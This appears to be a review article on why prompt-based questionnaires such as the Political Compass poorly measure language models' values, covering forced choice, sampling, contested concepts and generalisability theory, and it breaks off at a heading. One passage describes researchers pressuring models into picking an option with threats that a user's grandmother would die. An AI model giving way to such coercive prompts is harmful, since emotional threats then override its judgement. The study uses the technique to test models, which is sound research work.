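# Limits of prompt-based testing for capturing nuanced values in language models

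## What a prompt-based value test is

A prompt-based value test is a set of written questions that researchers ask a language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to infer what the model values. The Political Compass Test is among the most widely used. It began in 2000 as a website where people could find out where they stood politically, and it consists of 62 one-sentence propositions, such as "The rich are too highly taxed." The four possible answers range from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Answering "disagree" to this proposition moves the model slightly to the left on the final chart, and a researcher may conclude from all 62 answers that the model is left-leaning.

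A *value* here is a consideration, such as honesty, autonomy or, in this example, economic equality, that counts for or against something in a model's answers or actions. Using the word does not assume that the model has inner convictions. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) deliberately refers to values "manifested in" models rather than values that models have. Whether to tax the rich is also a *contested value question*, meaning that informed people disagree about it for defensible reasons. Such a question has no answer key against which to check a model's score.

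### From a proposition to a verdict

The researcher first writes a *prompt*, which is all the text the model receives, including the question, the answer options and any instructions or role. Röttger and colleagues first asked for the model's opinion, then gave the proposition and the numbered options. Some versions added an instruction such as "You have to pick one of the four options." The proposition is the *item*, the single question or situation under test, and a researcher can present one item through many prompts.

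This prompt contains the assumption that a respondent should take a side. The Political Compass has no neutral option, and the added instruction rules out a reply such as "it depends on the country". In this format, which researchers call a *forced choice*, the model must pick a listed option and cannot stay neutral or qualify its answer. The alternative is a *free answer*, which the model gives in its own words and a person or program then codes as agreement, disagreement or something else. The proposition also doesn't specify which country's rich people and taxes it is about. A person taking the quiz can assume it means the country they live in, but a model can't do this because it doesn't live in one.

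The model may then return "2) Disagree", three paragraphs on progressive taxation, or a statement that an AI has no opinions. Researchers need a way to turn these replies into data. Röttger and colleagues wrote a script that accepted a reply if it mentioned exactly one of the options and rejected it if it began with a phrase like "I'm sorry". *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), a study of how further training shifts a model's politics, instead labeled the options with letters and measured the probability that the model assigned to each letter as the start of its reply. It did this once with agreement listed first and once with disagreement first, then averaged the two results and kept the most probable option.

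Both methods treat the chosen label as a position on taxation. The choice could also result from a tendency to agree, a bias towards a particular letter, or the instruction to choose. The US National Council on Measurement in Education's *Assessment Glossary* calls such tendencies *response bias* because they push scores in a consistent direction for reasons unrelated to the quality being tested.

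The website converts the answers into numbers and computes a weighted sum for each of two axes, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian. My Democracy School's *The Political Compass* explains that each axis runs from −10 to +10. Adding answers together assumes that they measure the same thing, but the propositions cover many subjects. Fourteen of the 62 concern the economy, and the rest cover nation and world, personal and social life, religion and sex, including one on whether astrology accurately explains many things. The sum also hides individual answers, so two models that disagree about the death penalty can land on the same spot if they differ in the opposite direction on other propositions.

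The sum is meant to measure a *construct*, which is a quality such as economic leftness, as distinct from the answers the test collects. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts constructs with height, which we can measure directly. We can measure a construct only through indicators, and each indicator has its own errors, some from the item (a confusing phrase) and some from the occasion (a tired participant).

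The last step is to turn the coordinates into a claim about the model. Published studies mostly place chat models in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) places eight models there based on their open-ended answers, while *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) describes its own placements as a tendency, without claiming a stable ideological preference. Calling a model "left-leaning" goes beyond both the coordinates and the tendency. It assumes that other wordings and other questions would have produced the same placement, that the lean carries over into ordinary conversations, and that being on the left means the same thing for a chatbot as for a voter.

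*Reliability* is the degree to which a measurement stays the same when the tester changes conditions that should not matter. *Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports an interpretation of the score. *Value Portrait* (2025), a test of models' values, checked reliability by testing whether different items for the same value drew consistent answers, and validity by comparing its scoring with established measures of values. A test can be reliable without being valid. For example, a model that always picked option 1, whatever the proposition, would get the same score every time, but the score would not measure its politics. Under NCME's definition, validity applies to an interpretation of scores for a given use rather than to the test itself. The Political Compass might show that a new version of a model answers differently from the old one, yet be a poor guide to what either version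 writes when a student wants help with an essay on tax.

### Questionnaires made for people

An *instrument* is the whole test procedure, including the items, the prompt and the scoring rule. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) counted fourteen recently proposed instruments for measuring values or cultural orientation in language models. Five put human questionnaires to the models directly, five use new items written around an existing theory, and four draw on established test batteries, survey waves or item banks. Much of this research is therefore based on a handful of human questionnaires.

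The Political Compass is the least academic of them, and critics have faulted it for bias and for its thin theoretical basis. Teams from the World Values Survey, by contrast, have asked representative national samples in almost 100 countries about their beliefs and moral attitudes since 1981. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed the results into a map that plots each society on two axes (World Values Survey, *WVS Cultural Map*, 2023). One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects how large a part religious doctrine plays in a society. The other runs from survival to self-expression values and reflects how free individuals are to plan their lives apart from obligations to kin.

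The psychologist Shalom Schwartz studied the values of individuals. His theory has ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. It arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite, so someone who values self-direction highly tends to give conformity less weight. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) compares four instruments for measuring these values. Three are versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, with 21, 40 or 57 items, and the longest can distinguish 19 narrower values. Each item describes a person, as in "It is important to her never to annoy anyone", and respondents rate how much that person is like them.

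According to *Hofstede's Cultural Attitudes Research*, Geert Hofstede collected workplace data from more than 100,000 people while working as a psychologist at IBM between 1967 and 1973. He first derived four cultural dimensions from it: power distance (how far people accept unequal power), individualism, masculinity and uncertainty avoidance. Long-term orientation and indulgence were added later. The questionnaire for these dimensions is the Values Survey Module.

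Scores from one of these schemes can't be converted into scores from another. Didenko and colleagues point out that a score for self-direction in Schwartz's theory doesn't correspond to any position on the religious-to-secular axis of the Inglehart–Welzel map. Two papers on "the values of language models" may therefore measure different constructs.

All these questionnaires were designed for people, and many of the items make little sense without a human respondent. Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013) begins by asking respondents to think of an ideal job, disregarding any job they have now. The Portrait Values Questionnaire is based on the assumption, stated by Schwartz, that people can recognise their own values when they compare themselves with someone else. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) gave six models the 57-item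 version. Their basic prompt asked how much each described person "is like you", on a scale from 1 to 6, and told the model not to explain its reasoning. Human respondents know who "you" refers to, but a prompt given to a model may leave this unspecified.

Response scales can also fail to transfer. The World Values Survey uses ten-point scales for some questions. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) collapsed these into broad positive and negative categories after a pilot in which models could not reliably spread their probabilities over the finer steps.

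Hofstede's questionnaire is the hardest to justify for a single model. The conditions of use for Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module* restrict it to comparing matched samples from two or more societies, and exclude comparisons of individuals. The company warns that people who calculate their own scores learn mainly about themselves and cannot separate that from the culture they grew up in. Because a model is not a society, even a thousand of its replies do not make a matched sample. The questionnaire is also unreliable for comparing human populations. Eriksson and Gerlach (2021) tested three scales of the 2013 version in 57 countries and found that the resulting country scores correlated only weakly with other scores for the same dimensions. In *The concept of culture*, an essay published by BBVA OpenMind, Hofstede cautions more generally that values can only be inferred from how people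 act in various circumstances, and that what they write on questionnaires is one such act, which researchers should not always take literally.

### Why the same question draws different replies

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running it draws one. Because of this *sampling*, the same prompt can yield "agree" on one run and "disagree" on the next. A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature T, each probability p becomes proportional to p^(1/T). If a model gives "disagree" a probability of 60 per cent and "agree" 40 per cent, it will answer "disagree" in about 60 runs out of 100 at temperature 1, about 64 at 0.7, and all of them at 0.

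Temperature 0 makes results easier to repeat, and Röttger and colleagues used it throughout. It also hides how strongly a model favors its answer, since a model split 60 to 40 between two answers gives the same response as one split 99 to 1. It doesn't remove all variation in practice, either. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment by the company Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts, because servers process requests in batches and the batching slightly alters the arithmetic.

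Instructions are a separate source of variation. Besides their basic prompt, Rozen and colleagues tried four others, which told the model to answer as a person with a given value, as someone of a stated age, gender, occupation and hobby, as a character it had invented earlier, or as someone with a particular name. They ran each of the five prompts 300 times per model, at temperatures 0 and 0.7. Repeating a prompt averages out random variation and gives a precise estimate of how the model answers that prompt, but it doesn't remove the effect of the wording.

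After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers train it further on human judgements of its replies, which also teaches it to follow instructions, including instructions about format. Röttger and colleagues argue that this second stage gives a model default positions, so a value test has at least something to measure. But models differ in how reliably they follow instructions. One version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, always chose an option when told to, while GPT-4 hardly ever did. A completed questionnaire therefore partly reflects how the model was trained to follow format instructions.

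### What people want to know, and what a test can tell them

Much of the interest in testing models' political leanings comes from worry that a model with such a leaning may sway some of the millions of people who talk to it. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites an experiment by Potter and colleagues in which Trump supporters leaned more towards Biden after debating with a model. Public bodies are also concerned about neutrality. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for the German public sector, notes that researchers commonly give models the Political Compass or the Wahl-O-Mat, an online tool that compares voters' positions with those of the parties. MÖVE instead tests models' stance on the values of the German constitution, which belong to no party.

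Governments also want to know whether a model fits their culture. Didenko and colleagues describe state-funded "sovereign" models, meant to reduce dependence on systems whose foreign norms might influence decisions in hiring or customer service. For safety, the pressing question is what a model prioritizes when its goals conflict. Didenko and colleagues also discuss AIRiskDilemmas, an item bank used to rank a model's priorities through scenarios written to have no definite solution.

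These purposes need claims of different strength. The narrowest claim is that a model gave a certain answer to a certain prompt, such as choosing "disagree" when given the tax proposition and four options. A saved transcript is enough to establish this. A broader claim is that the model tends to answer this way in a particular use, such as helping people write opinion pieces on taxation. To support it, a researcher needs a fair sample of such requests. A public agency choosing a drafting assistant needs only this kind of evidence, about drafting. The broadest claim is that the model holds the value in general, across topics, wordings, formats and settings. Anyone who promises that a system will put honesty first wherever it is deployed is making a claim of this kind.

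How far a result generalizes depends on *test scope*, the range of topics, wordings, formats, settings and models that the test samples. Schwartz's questionnaires for people leave out context on purpose because he conceives of basic values as holding across situations. Studies in hundreds of human samples have found the same values and the same relations between them. Researchers who give the questionnaires to a model use the same design without that evidence. Röttger and colleagues recommend "local rather than global claims", limited to the setting tested. Nine of the twelve earlier Political Compass studies they reviewed did not check robustness beyond, at most, running the same prompts again.

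## Why one answer says little about a value

A model's answer to one prompt is weak evidence about a value, however often a researcher repeats the prompt. Four arguments, some stronger than others, explain why. They concern trade-offs, the meaning of value words, the circumstances a prompt leaves out, and the influence of the question on the answer. The arguments draw on philosophy and on psychological research with people, and most are older than language models.

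### Trade-offs

Suppose two models each rate the importance of honesty at 10 out of 10. A novelist shows both a dull manuscript. One model calls it dull and the other praises the dialogue. The ratings didn't predict this difference because neither model had to weigh honesty against kindness or anything else when giving them.

*ValuesML*, a paper on detecting values in news and political manifestos, summarises psychological research as showing that people share a near-universal set of values but differ in the relative importance they give them. If nearly everyone endorses honesty, endorsing it reveals little about a person, and the differences that guide choices lie in how people rank their values. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, calls most values relative for a similar reason. They help people pick the better of several acceptable options, and they often conflict,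 as when the more sustainable product is the less safe one.

In a similar test on people, Howard, Bansback and colleagues (2017, *Recognizing difficult trade-offs*) asked 810 patients aged 50 and over, in 20 Canadian family practices, to rate how much nine considerations would matter in choosing treatment near the end of life. Being comfortable, having more time with family, and not having death prolonged each had a median rating of 10 out of 10. Living as long as possible had a median of 8. The researchers had expected patients who cared more about comfort to care less about a long life, but the two ratings rose together very slightly (a correlation of 0.08). Patients also chose among five levels of life-sustaining treatment, from every possible measure to comfort care only. The strongest link between any rating and these choices was 0.13, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a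 perfect one. The links may be weak partly because ratings bunched at the top of the scale vary too little to relate closely to choices, but such bunching is predictable when people are asked about values one at a time.

Some values may not trade off at all, and a single "never" could in principle describe such a value fully. Heylighen counts a parent's duty to care for a child among the few absolute values. But the psychologists Baron and Leshner explain why it is risky to accept claims that a value is absolute. If some people say that a forest has infinite value and others say the same of human life, no measure of value can settle how to divide a budget between them, yet somebody has to divide it. A tester who gets the answer that honesty is absolute still has to find out how the model responds when honesty conflicts with another value it labels absolute.

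### Disputed words

Some value words have no agreed meaning. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie described concepts whose users disagree endlessly about their proper use, using "perfectly respectable arguments and evidence". Such a concept expresses approval of an achievement that has several parts, and people can rank the parts differently without contradicting themselves. New circumstances can also change what counts as an instance of the concept. Each side knows that others use the word differently, and defends its own use against theirs.

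Democracy is one of Gallie's examples. For some people it means above all that a majority can choose and remove governments. Others stress that every citizen can reach political office on equal terms, or that citizens continuously take part in political life. If an item reads "Democracy is the best form of government", the tester can't tell which of these the model's agreement refers to. Rewriting it as "Citizens should be able to vote a government out" removes the ambiguity, but only because the item writer has chosen the majority reading for every respondent.

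According to Gallie, social justice can mean that people should get what they merit, or that everyone who cooperates should receive what a worthwhile life requires. A model that disagrees with "The rich are too highly taxed" may reject the merit reading, or it may accept that reading but deny that the rich have earned their money.

A critic can object that these disputes are just confusion, and that people who use one word for several concepts should give each its own name. Gallie answered with an invented sport in which teams compete to bowl best, one relying on speed and another on direction, without points or official judges. Gallie argued that the teams are playing the same game if they all model their play on the same admired predecessor and their rivalry plausibly helps to keep that standard of play alive, but admitted that this defence is "conditional in the extreme". Test designers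 face the same problem whether "democracy" is one disputed concept or three confused ones, because an item that uses the word mixes several readings and replacing the word limits the item to one of them.

Designers of AI tests often don't state which interpretation of a value they are testing. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than half of which used a contested definition or none. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) offers a partial remedy by separating the broad background concept from the "systematized" one, the specific version that a test is meant to measure. Critics can then dispute the definition and the test items separately, and readers can see which version a score refers to. The definition still isn't neutral. *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept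 in human--computer interaction* (2026) concludes that nobody who works with such concepts can avoid making normative choices.

This argument is stronger for some words than for others. Gallie suggested that the central concepts of ethics, unlike democracy or art, appear to have a single everyday description that everyone acknowledges. If honesty is one of these concepts, it is a safer subject for a short test question than justice. Heylighen is less confident about words that look plain, and notes that people disagree over whether drugs, junk food and abortion count as harm.

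### Missing circumstances

Many people who value honesty would hesitate to tell a man with dementia, for the fifth time that day, that his wife died years ago, but would still expect a doctor to give a patient a true diagnosis. A test question asking whether one should always tell the truth mentions neither case, so the tester can't tell which of them the answer would fit.

Gallie similarly observed that a person's proper use of a contested concept in one situation is no sure guide to how that person will use it next. Howard and colleagues note a practical version of this problem in medicine, where advance directives, in which patients give instructions for their future treatment, are of limited use because the instructions may not apply to the situation that arises. It also does not seem feasible to list the right weights beforehand. Heylighen imagines a buyer with 24 criteria, who would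 have to know whether sustainability matters three times as much as safety or one and a half times, and whether the criteria simply add up.

Schwartz's theory treats values as beliefs that hold across situations, which seems to conflict with the idea that values depend on the situation. Both can be true if a value always matters but its weight changes. For example, lying to a dementia patient is uncomfortable because honesty still matters there. A short test item can therefore show at most that a value matters. A more detailed item specifies the circumstances, but the answer is evidence mainly about similar cases. To learn how a value's weight changes, a tester has to ask about many situations.

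### Preferences that the question helps to create

The arguments so far assume that a preference exists before anyone asks about it. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews two decades of experiments that cast doubt on this. In one, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered gamblers in a Las Vegas casino two bets. One gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, and the gamblers chose them about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88 per cent put the higher price on the one with the big prize, including 87 per cent of those who had chosen the other bet.

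The same thing happens with weightier subjects than gambling. In another experiment, respondents chose between two road-safety programmes, and 67 per cent chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other respondents saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. Their figures implied that only 4 per cent would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. Slovic's explanation is that each format draws attention to different features. People pricing a gamble give more weight to the size of the prize because it is also a sum of money, whereas people making a choice look for a good reason, such as saving lives. A rating scale and a forced choice could therefore give different results for the same person's values without either being defective.

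The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit these reversals. They designed their experiments to address thirteen criticisms and possible flaws, but the reversals persisted. Two later teams eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Those conditions may have brought out preferences people already had, or may have taught people to be consistent.

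How much to conclude from this depends on what a researcher assumes at the start. *Knowing What You Want* (2011) calls the belief that careful questioning reveals well-defined opinions "an article of faith" among those who study value judgements. In *Value Elicitation* (1991), Baruch Fischhoff found that disciplines make different assumptions about what there is to elicit, and so run different risks of reading too much or too little into a reply. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012) take a middle position in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, holding that people construct specific preferences from more basic values. *Unstable values in lifesaving decisions* (2011) likewise notes that researchers often regard core values as relatively stable even though expressed preferences shift.

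This is the weakest of the four arguments when applied to language models, because all of the evidence comes from people. Computing each answer afresh from the prompt, as a model does, doesn't necessarily make the answers unstable, since a calculator also works afresh each time and its answers are stable. Only experiments that change the format while keeping the topic fixed can show how stable a model's answers are.

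### Three kinds of pluralism

On a contested question, a developer may prefer a model that can represent several sides to one that favours a single side. This goal is known as pluralism. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three versions of it. Testing for each requires evidence that one answer can't supply.

An *Overton-pluralistic* model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to the queries it receives. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. One long reply can set out every reasonable view on taxing the rich, but it is no evidence that the model would do the same for another query. A reply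 of "2) Disagree" can't present the range for any query. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that longer conversational replies typically do share a few perspectives, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to do so. A forced-choice test would hide the result of that training. Even when a model can answer freely, someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and deciding badly produces false balance.

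A *steerably pluralistic* model can answer faithfully from a specified perspective, such as a culture or a school of ethics, meaning that its response is consistent with that perspective or follows from it. Testing this requires asking the same question from several perspectives, because a model that gives a convincing libertarian answer on taxes may fail to give a socialist one. Faithfulness is also hard to judge from verdicts alone. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of decisions in organisations, found a domain in which models reached similar accuracy although their decision processes differed widely in how well they matched the organisation's policy. Asking for reasons helps only partly, because a model can imitate moral reasoning.

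A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 60 per cent of a country's voters disagree with the tax proposition and 40 per cent agree, the model should disagree in about 60 runs out of 100. A single "agree" is consistent with this model and with one that agrees every time. Estimating the share to within five percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 370 runs. A tester who can read the model's probabilities directly needs only one run, but learns the distribution only for that prompt. The tester must also name the population, and Sorensen and colleagues ask which population would be right for a general chatbot.

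The three goals can conflict. A model that always presents both sides never simply answers "disagree", so it can't match voters who do. The same answer can count as a success or a failure depending on which kind of pluralism the developer wanted.

### The arithmetic of one prompt

Generalisability theory, a branch of the statistics of testing, gives a way to calculate how much a single answer is worth. Brennan (2021), in *Coefficients and Indices in G Theory*, dates its essentials to technical reports that Cronbach, Gleser and Rajaratnam produced in 1960 and 1961. Suppose researchers give several models the same situations in the same wordings, and score each answer for the weight it gives to honesty. The variance that affects how the models compare has four parts:

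- model: differences between models that persist across wordings and situations
- model-by-wording: differences that arise because a rewording affects some models more than others
- model-by-situation: differences that arise because a change of situation does so
- residual: everything left over, including random variation between runs

Only the model part is evidence of a general value. The *generalisability coefficient*, G, is the share of variance that this part makes up once the researchers have averaged over all their prompts. It runs from 0 to 1. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, gives a formula for AI models that grade language learners' writing. The version for comparing models' values, with w wordings, s situations and r runs of each prompt, is:

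G = model / (model + model-by-wording/w + model-by-situation/s + residual/(w × s × r))

If the four parts were 1 for the value, 1 for wording, 2 for situation and 1 for the residual, one prompt run once would give 1/(1 + 1 + 2 + 1) = 0.20. Running it 100 times shrinks only the residual, from 1 to 0.01, and gives 1/4.01, or about 0.25. Presenting 20 situations in 5 wordings each also takes 100 answers, but it shrinks the wording part to 0.2 and the situation part to 0.1 as well, which gives 1/(1 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.01), or about 0.76.

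| Wordings | Situations | Runs of each prompt | Answers per model | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 20 | 1 | 100 | 0.76 |

In this example, the coefficient cannot exceed 0.50 with a single wording, however many situations the researchers add, because the model-by-wording part stays at 1. The example slightly overstates the benefit of repetition because it treats the whole residual as random. In practice, some of the residual comes from particular combinations of wording and situation, which more runs don't remove. Researchers would have to measure the four parts to get real values, but Kishore's simulated grading data show the same pattern. Five runs of one set-up raised the coefficient only from 0.74 to 0.78, while one run with each of three grading models raised it to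 0.87.

The calculation also shows why a narrower claim takes less testing to support. The Council of Europe's *Generalizability Theory* distinguishes between conditions that a researcher treats as a sample of a larger universe and conditions that are of interest in themselves. An agency that will only use one wording can treat it as fixed. The model-by-wording part then counts as signal, and 20 situations with one run each give 2/(2 + 0.1 + 0.05), or about 0.93.

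A high coefficient shows that a test ranks models consistently, but it doesn't reflect the effect of a leading phrase that raises every model's score equally. For claims about absolute levels, NCME's *Introduction to Generalizability Theory Slides* (2025) list a separate index of dependability, which counts such shifts as error. A high coefficient also doesn't establish validity. Kishore built a bias towards longer texts into the simulated grades, and the resulting score included that bias as if it were signal. A tendency to agree could distort a value test in the same way.

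### When a few answers are enough

The same formula supports the opposite conclusion when models differ strongly and uniformly. If the model part were 16 instead of 1 and the other three parts stayed the same, one prompt would give 16/20 = 0.80. Some safety behaviour may be like this. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three AI judges assess whether models' replies crossed safety lines. About 94 per cent of the cases were clearly safe, and the judges disagreed mostly on the borderline 6 per cent. Prompt wording by itself accounted for less than 0.5 per cent of the variance, wordings that affected the judges differently accounted for another 12.4 per cent, and the choice of judge accounted for 43.8 per cent.

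This is good evidence that testing many rewordings can waste money when cases are clear. It is weaker evidence for contested values, which resemble the borderline cases. One answer is enough if the disposition is uniform, but a tester can learn that it is uniform only by varying the questions. Messing adds that error from the choice of prompt and judge doesn't shrink as the number of items grows, so a bigger test with the same set-up can make researchers more confident without making their results more accurate.

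A single answer is most informative when it contradicts a universal claim. If a developer says that a model never deceives users, one clear case of deception refutes the claim. Whether a case is clear depends on what counts as deception, and even a clear case doesn't show whether the model deceives users in one conversation in ten or one in a million. Supporting the claim takes many more answers. One honest answer rules out, at 95 per cent confidence, only deception rates above 95 per cent. A hundred honest answers to independently sampled requests lower that limit to about 3 per cent, and only for requests of the kind sampled.

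## Forced choices compared with free answers

Changing only the answer format while keeping the topic fixed means that any difference in the results comes from the format. In January 2024, Röttger and colleagues did this with the 62 propositions of the Political Compass. They first offered the test's four answer options without requiring a choice, then required one in four increasingly forceful ways, then reworded the opening question, and finally removed the options and asked for free text. The models they tested are now old, but other researchers have repeated parts of the comparison on newer ones.

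### The Political Compass with and without pressure

A review of earlier work prompted the experiment. Röttger and colleagues found 57 articles that mentioned both the political compass and language models, 12 of which had used the test on a model. Ten of the 12 used prompts meant to make the model pick one option. One team said this gave the model "the freedom to manifest its inherent biases". The other two had models answer freely, then used software to convert the text into agreement or disagreement. Forcing didn't always work. In a study of 24 models, David Rozado repeated each prompt up to ten times until he got a usable answer, and picked one at random if he got none.

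When they weren't told to choose an option, most of the ten models that Röttger and colleagues tested rarely did. Three of the four GPT models gave no valid answer to any proposition, and the fourth gave only one. Zephyr, a small open model, gave none. Among the Llama 2 models, the share of valid answers ranged from 6.5 to 45.2 per cent. Even the two Mistral models, which chose most often, failed to pick an option for at least a quarter of the propositions.

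Two of the researchers then read 100 of the invalid replies. In 95 of them the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, but it usually still discussed the proposition. Sixty-three replies argued both sides, 22 argued one side, and only 6 were refusals.

The mildest form of pressure was "Only answer with the label." The strongest added that otherwise the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. Under pressure, the two GPT-3.5 models gave valid answers at least 80.6 per cent of the time. The Llama 2 models followed plain instructions but stopped complying once the prompt included threats of bad consequences. GPT-4 hardly ever complied. A forced test therefore can't measure some models at all, and a phrase that works on one model can fail on another.

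To test the effect of rewording, the researchers gave ten near-identical opening questions to the two models that complied most, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. GPT-3.5 landed at (−1.5, −1.9) on the chart when asked how it "perceives" the propositions, and at (−3.2, −4.4) when asked to "state" its opinion. That gap is bigger than the one between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own chart for the 2020 election. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter under all ten wordings, though their positions within it changed.

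In the free-text condition, the model responded to each proposition in a form such as a blog post or an answer to a podcast host. The prompt no longer listed options but still told the model to take a clear stance. GPT-4 labelled each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and matched human labels on at least 99 per cent of a sample of 200. On 19 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed when choosing from the list but mostly disagreed when writing freely. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any proposition.

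Röttger and colleagues describe this as a move towards right-leaning, libertarian answers. About two thirds of the changes on economic propositions went from left to right, and most of those on social propositions went from authoritarian to libertarian. But a simpler possible explanation for the one-way pattern is that models tend to agree when they pick from a list. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Dentella and colleagues that found such a tendency towards affirmative answers. If agreement counts as left-wing on most of the economic propositions that flipped, a weaker tendency to agree in free answers would look like a move to the right.

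Free text is closer to what people ask of a chatbot, but it isn't a stable record of opinion either. Changing the writing task reversed GPT-3.5's position on 13 propositions and Mistral's on 10. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested ten recent models in both formats and found that one-sided assumptions in a question affected free text particularly strongly.

### What a forced choice discards

A forced answer leaves out any conditions the model would attach to it. A model that would raise taxes on the rich everywhere and one that would raise them only where the rich now pay little may both answer "disagree" to the tax proposition. They would get the same score, although they would advise a finance minister differently.

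The neutral and two-sided replies that the format rules out may be the most important finding. A developer who wants Overton pluralism would see 63 two-sided replies out of 100 as a good sign, but a forced-choice test counts them as missing data. Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model takes a side only under pressure, its choice is poor evidence of its default values, though it can still show which side the model takes when it must choose. Adding a neutral option would not completely solve the problem, because the invalid replies were too varied to fit even a longer list.

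Some newer models also give balanced answers when the format permits it. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B with 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Medicare for All would". Before its training on human preferences, the model continued this one with "be a disaster for the American people", and it took left-wing positions on other prompts. The finished version answered every political prompt with a neutral description or a list of arguments. Tam suggests that the left lean in earlier studies may therefore come from the forced format. This is plausible, but it rests on comparing one small model's free answers with other researchers' results on other models.

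In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to choose between pairs of values, such as truthfulness and privacy, first with only those two options and then with "Equal Preference" and "Depends" added. With the extra options, the share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2 to 100 per cent across models. The models differed more when asked to choose between actions in detailed dilemmas. Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 mostly kept picking an action, while versions of Mistral 3 8B almost always gave a neutral answer. A forced test would have produced a full ranking of values for all of them.

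### Indecision over a kidney

Offering a neutral option doesn't guarantee that models will use it. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked eight models which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients varied in age, number of dependants and alcohol consumption. Each model judged 14 pairs from an earlier study of people, 60 times per pair. Nine pairs differed in one attribute and five in several.

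The models generally agreed with the human majority in favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers, but not always about dependants. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, favoured patients with fewer dependants. The models' answers also varied much less than the human answers. Across all pairs, 17.31 per cent of human answers went against the majority choice, while the figure for the models ranged from 0.24 to 6.31 per cent.

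This difference doesn't by itself show that people were more undecided, because a person can hold a minority view with complete confidence. The comparison is also between many people and repeated runs of one system. The researchers reply that a single deployed system's answers, over repeated runs, should match the distribution of human judgements. This is distributional pluralism, but a hospital might reasonably prefer a system that treats identical cases identically.

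A third option, "Flip a coin", tested indecision more directly. People used it for nearly every pair, but most models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models, though far less than people. Replacing it with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" changed how often some models chose the third option, but the rate stayed low. *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), a Penn State news article about the study, quotes Hosseini's suggestion that people express indecision "perhaps because they don't want to accept agency". If so, some human coin flips reflect discomfort with responsibility rather than evenly balanced reasons, and a model's failure to copy them is not obviously a defect.

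Training the models on 3,960 decisions from 132 people made them less decisive. But in more than 60 per cent of the cases where the trained models flipped a coin, the person had chosen a patient, and the models did not flip in more than 75 per cent of the cases where the person had. They learned to express indecision but not when it was appropriate. A tester who reports only how often a model stays neutral would miss this problem.

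A follow-up by three members of the team, *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), found nearly the opposite. It gave 12 models kidney-allocation cases in which one patient's drinking, drug use, smoking or diet may have contributed to the illness. The models held patients responsible for their behaviour about as much as people did, with averages of 4.43 and 4.42 on a five-point scale. Most people then gave the kidney to the less culpable patient. The models usually chose to allocate it at random, and they answered that allocating it according to behaviour would be unfair.

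In this study, choosing random allocation seems to reflect a view about fairness rather than an inability to decide. The two experiments used different models and wording. The second described one patient as receiving the kidney because of the other's "negative attribute", which may have prompted the objection about fairness. Asking each question in a separate conversation made little difference, so the earlier questions about responsibility don't explain the result. A coin flip can mean that the model finds the reasons evenly balanced or that it rejects the proposed reason, and the tester needs the model's explanation to tell which.

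### Options outside the dilemma

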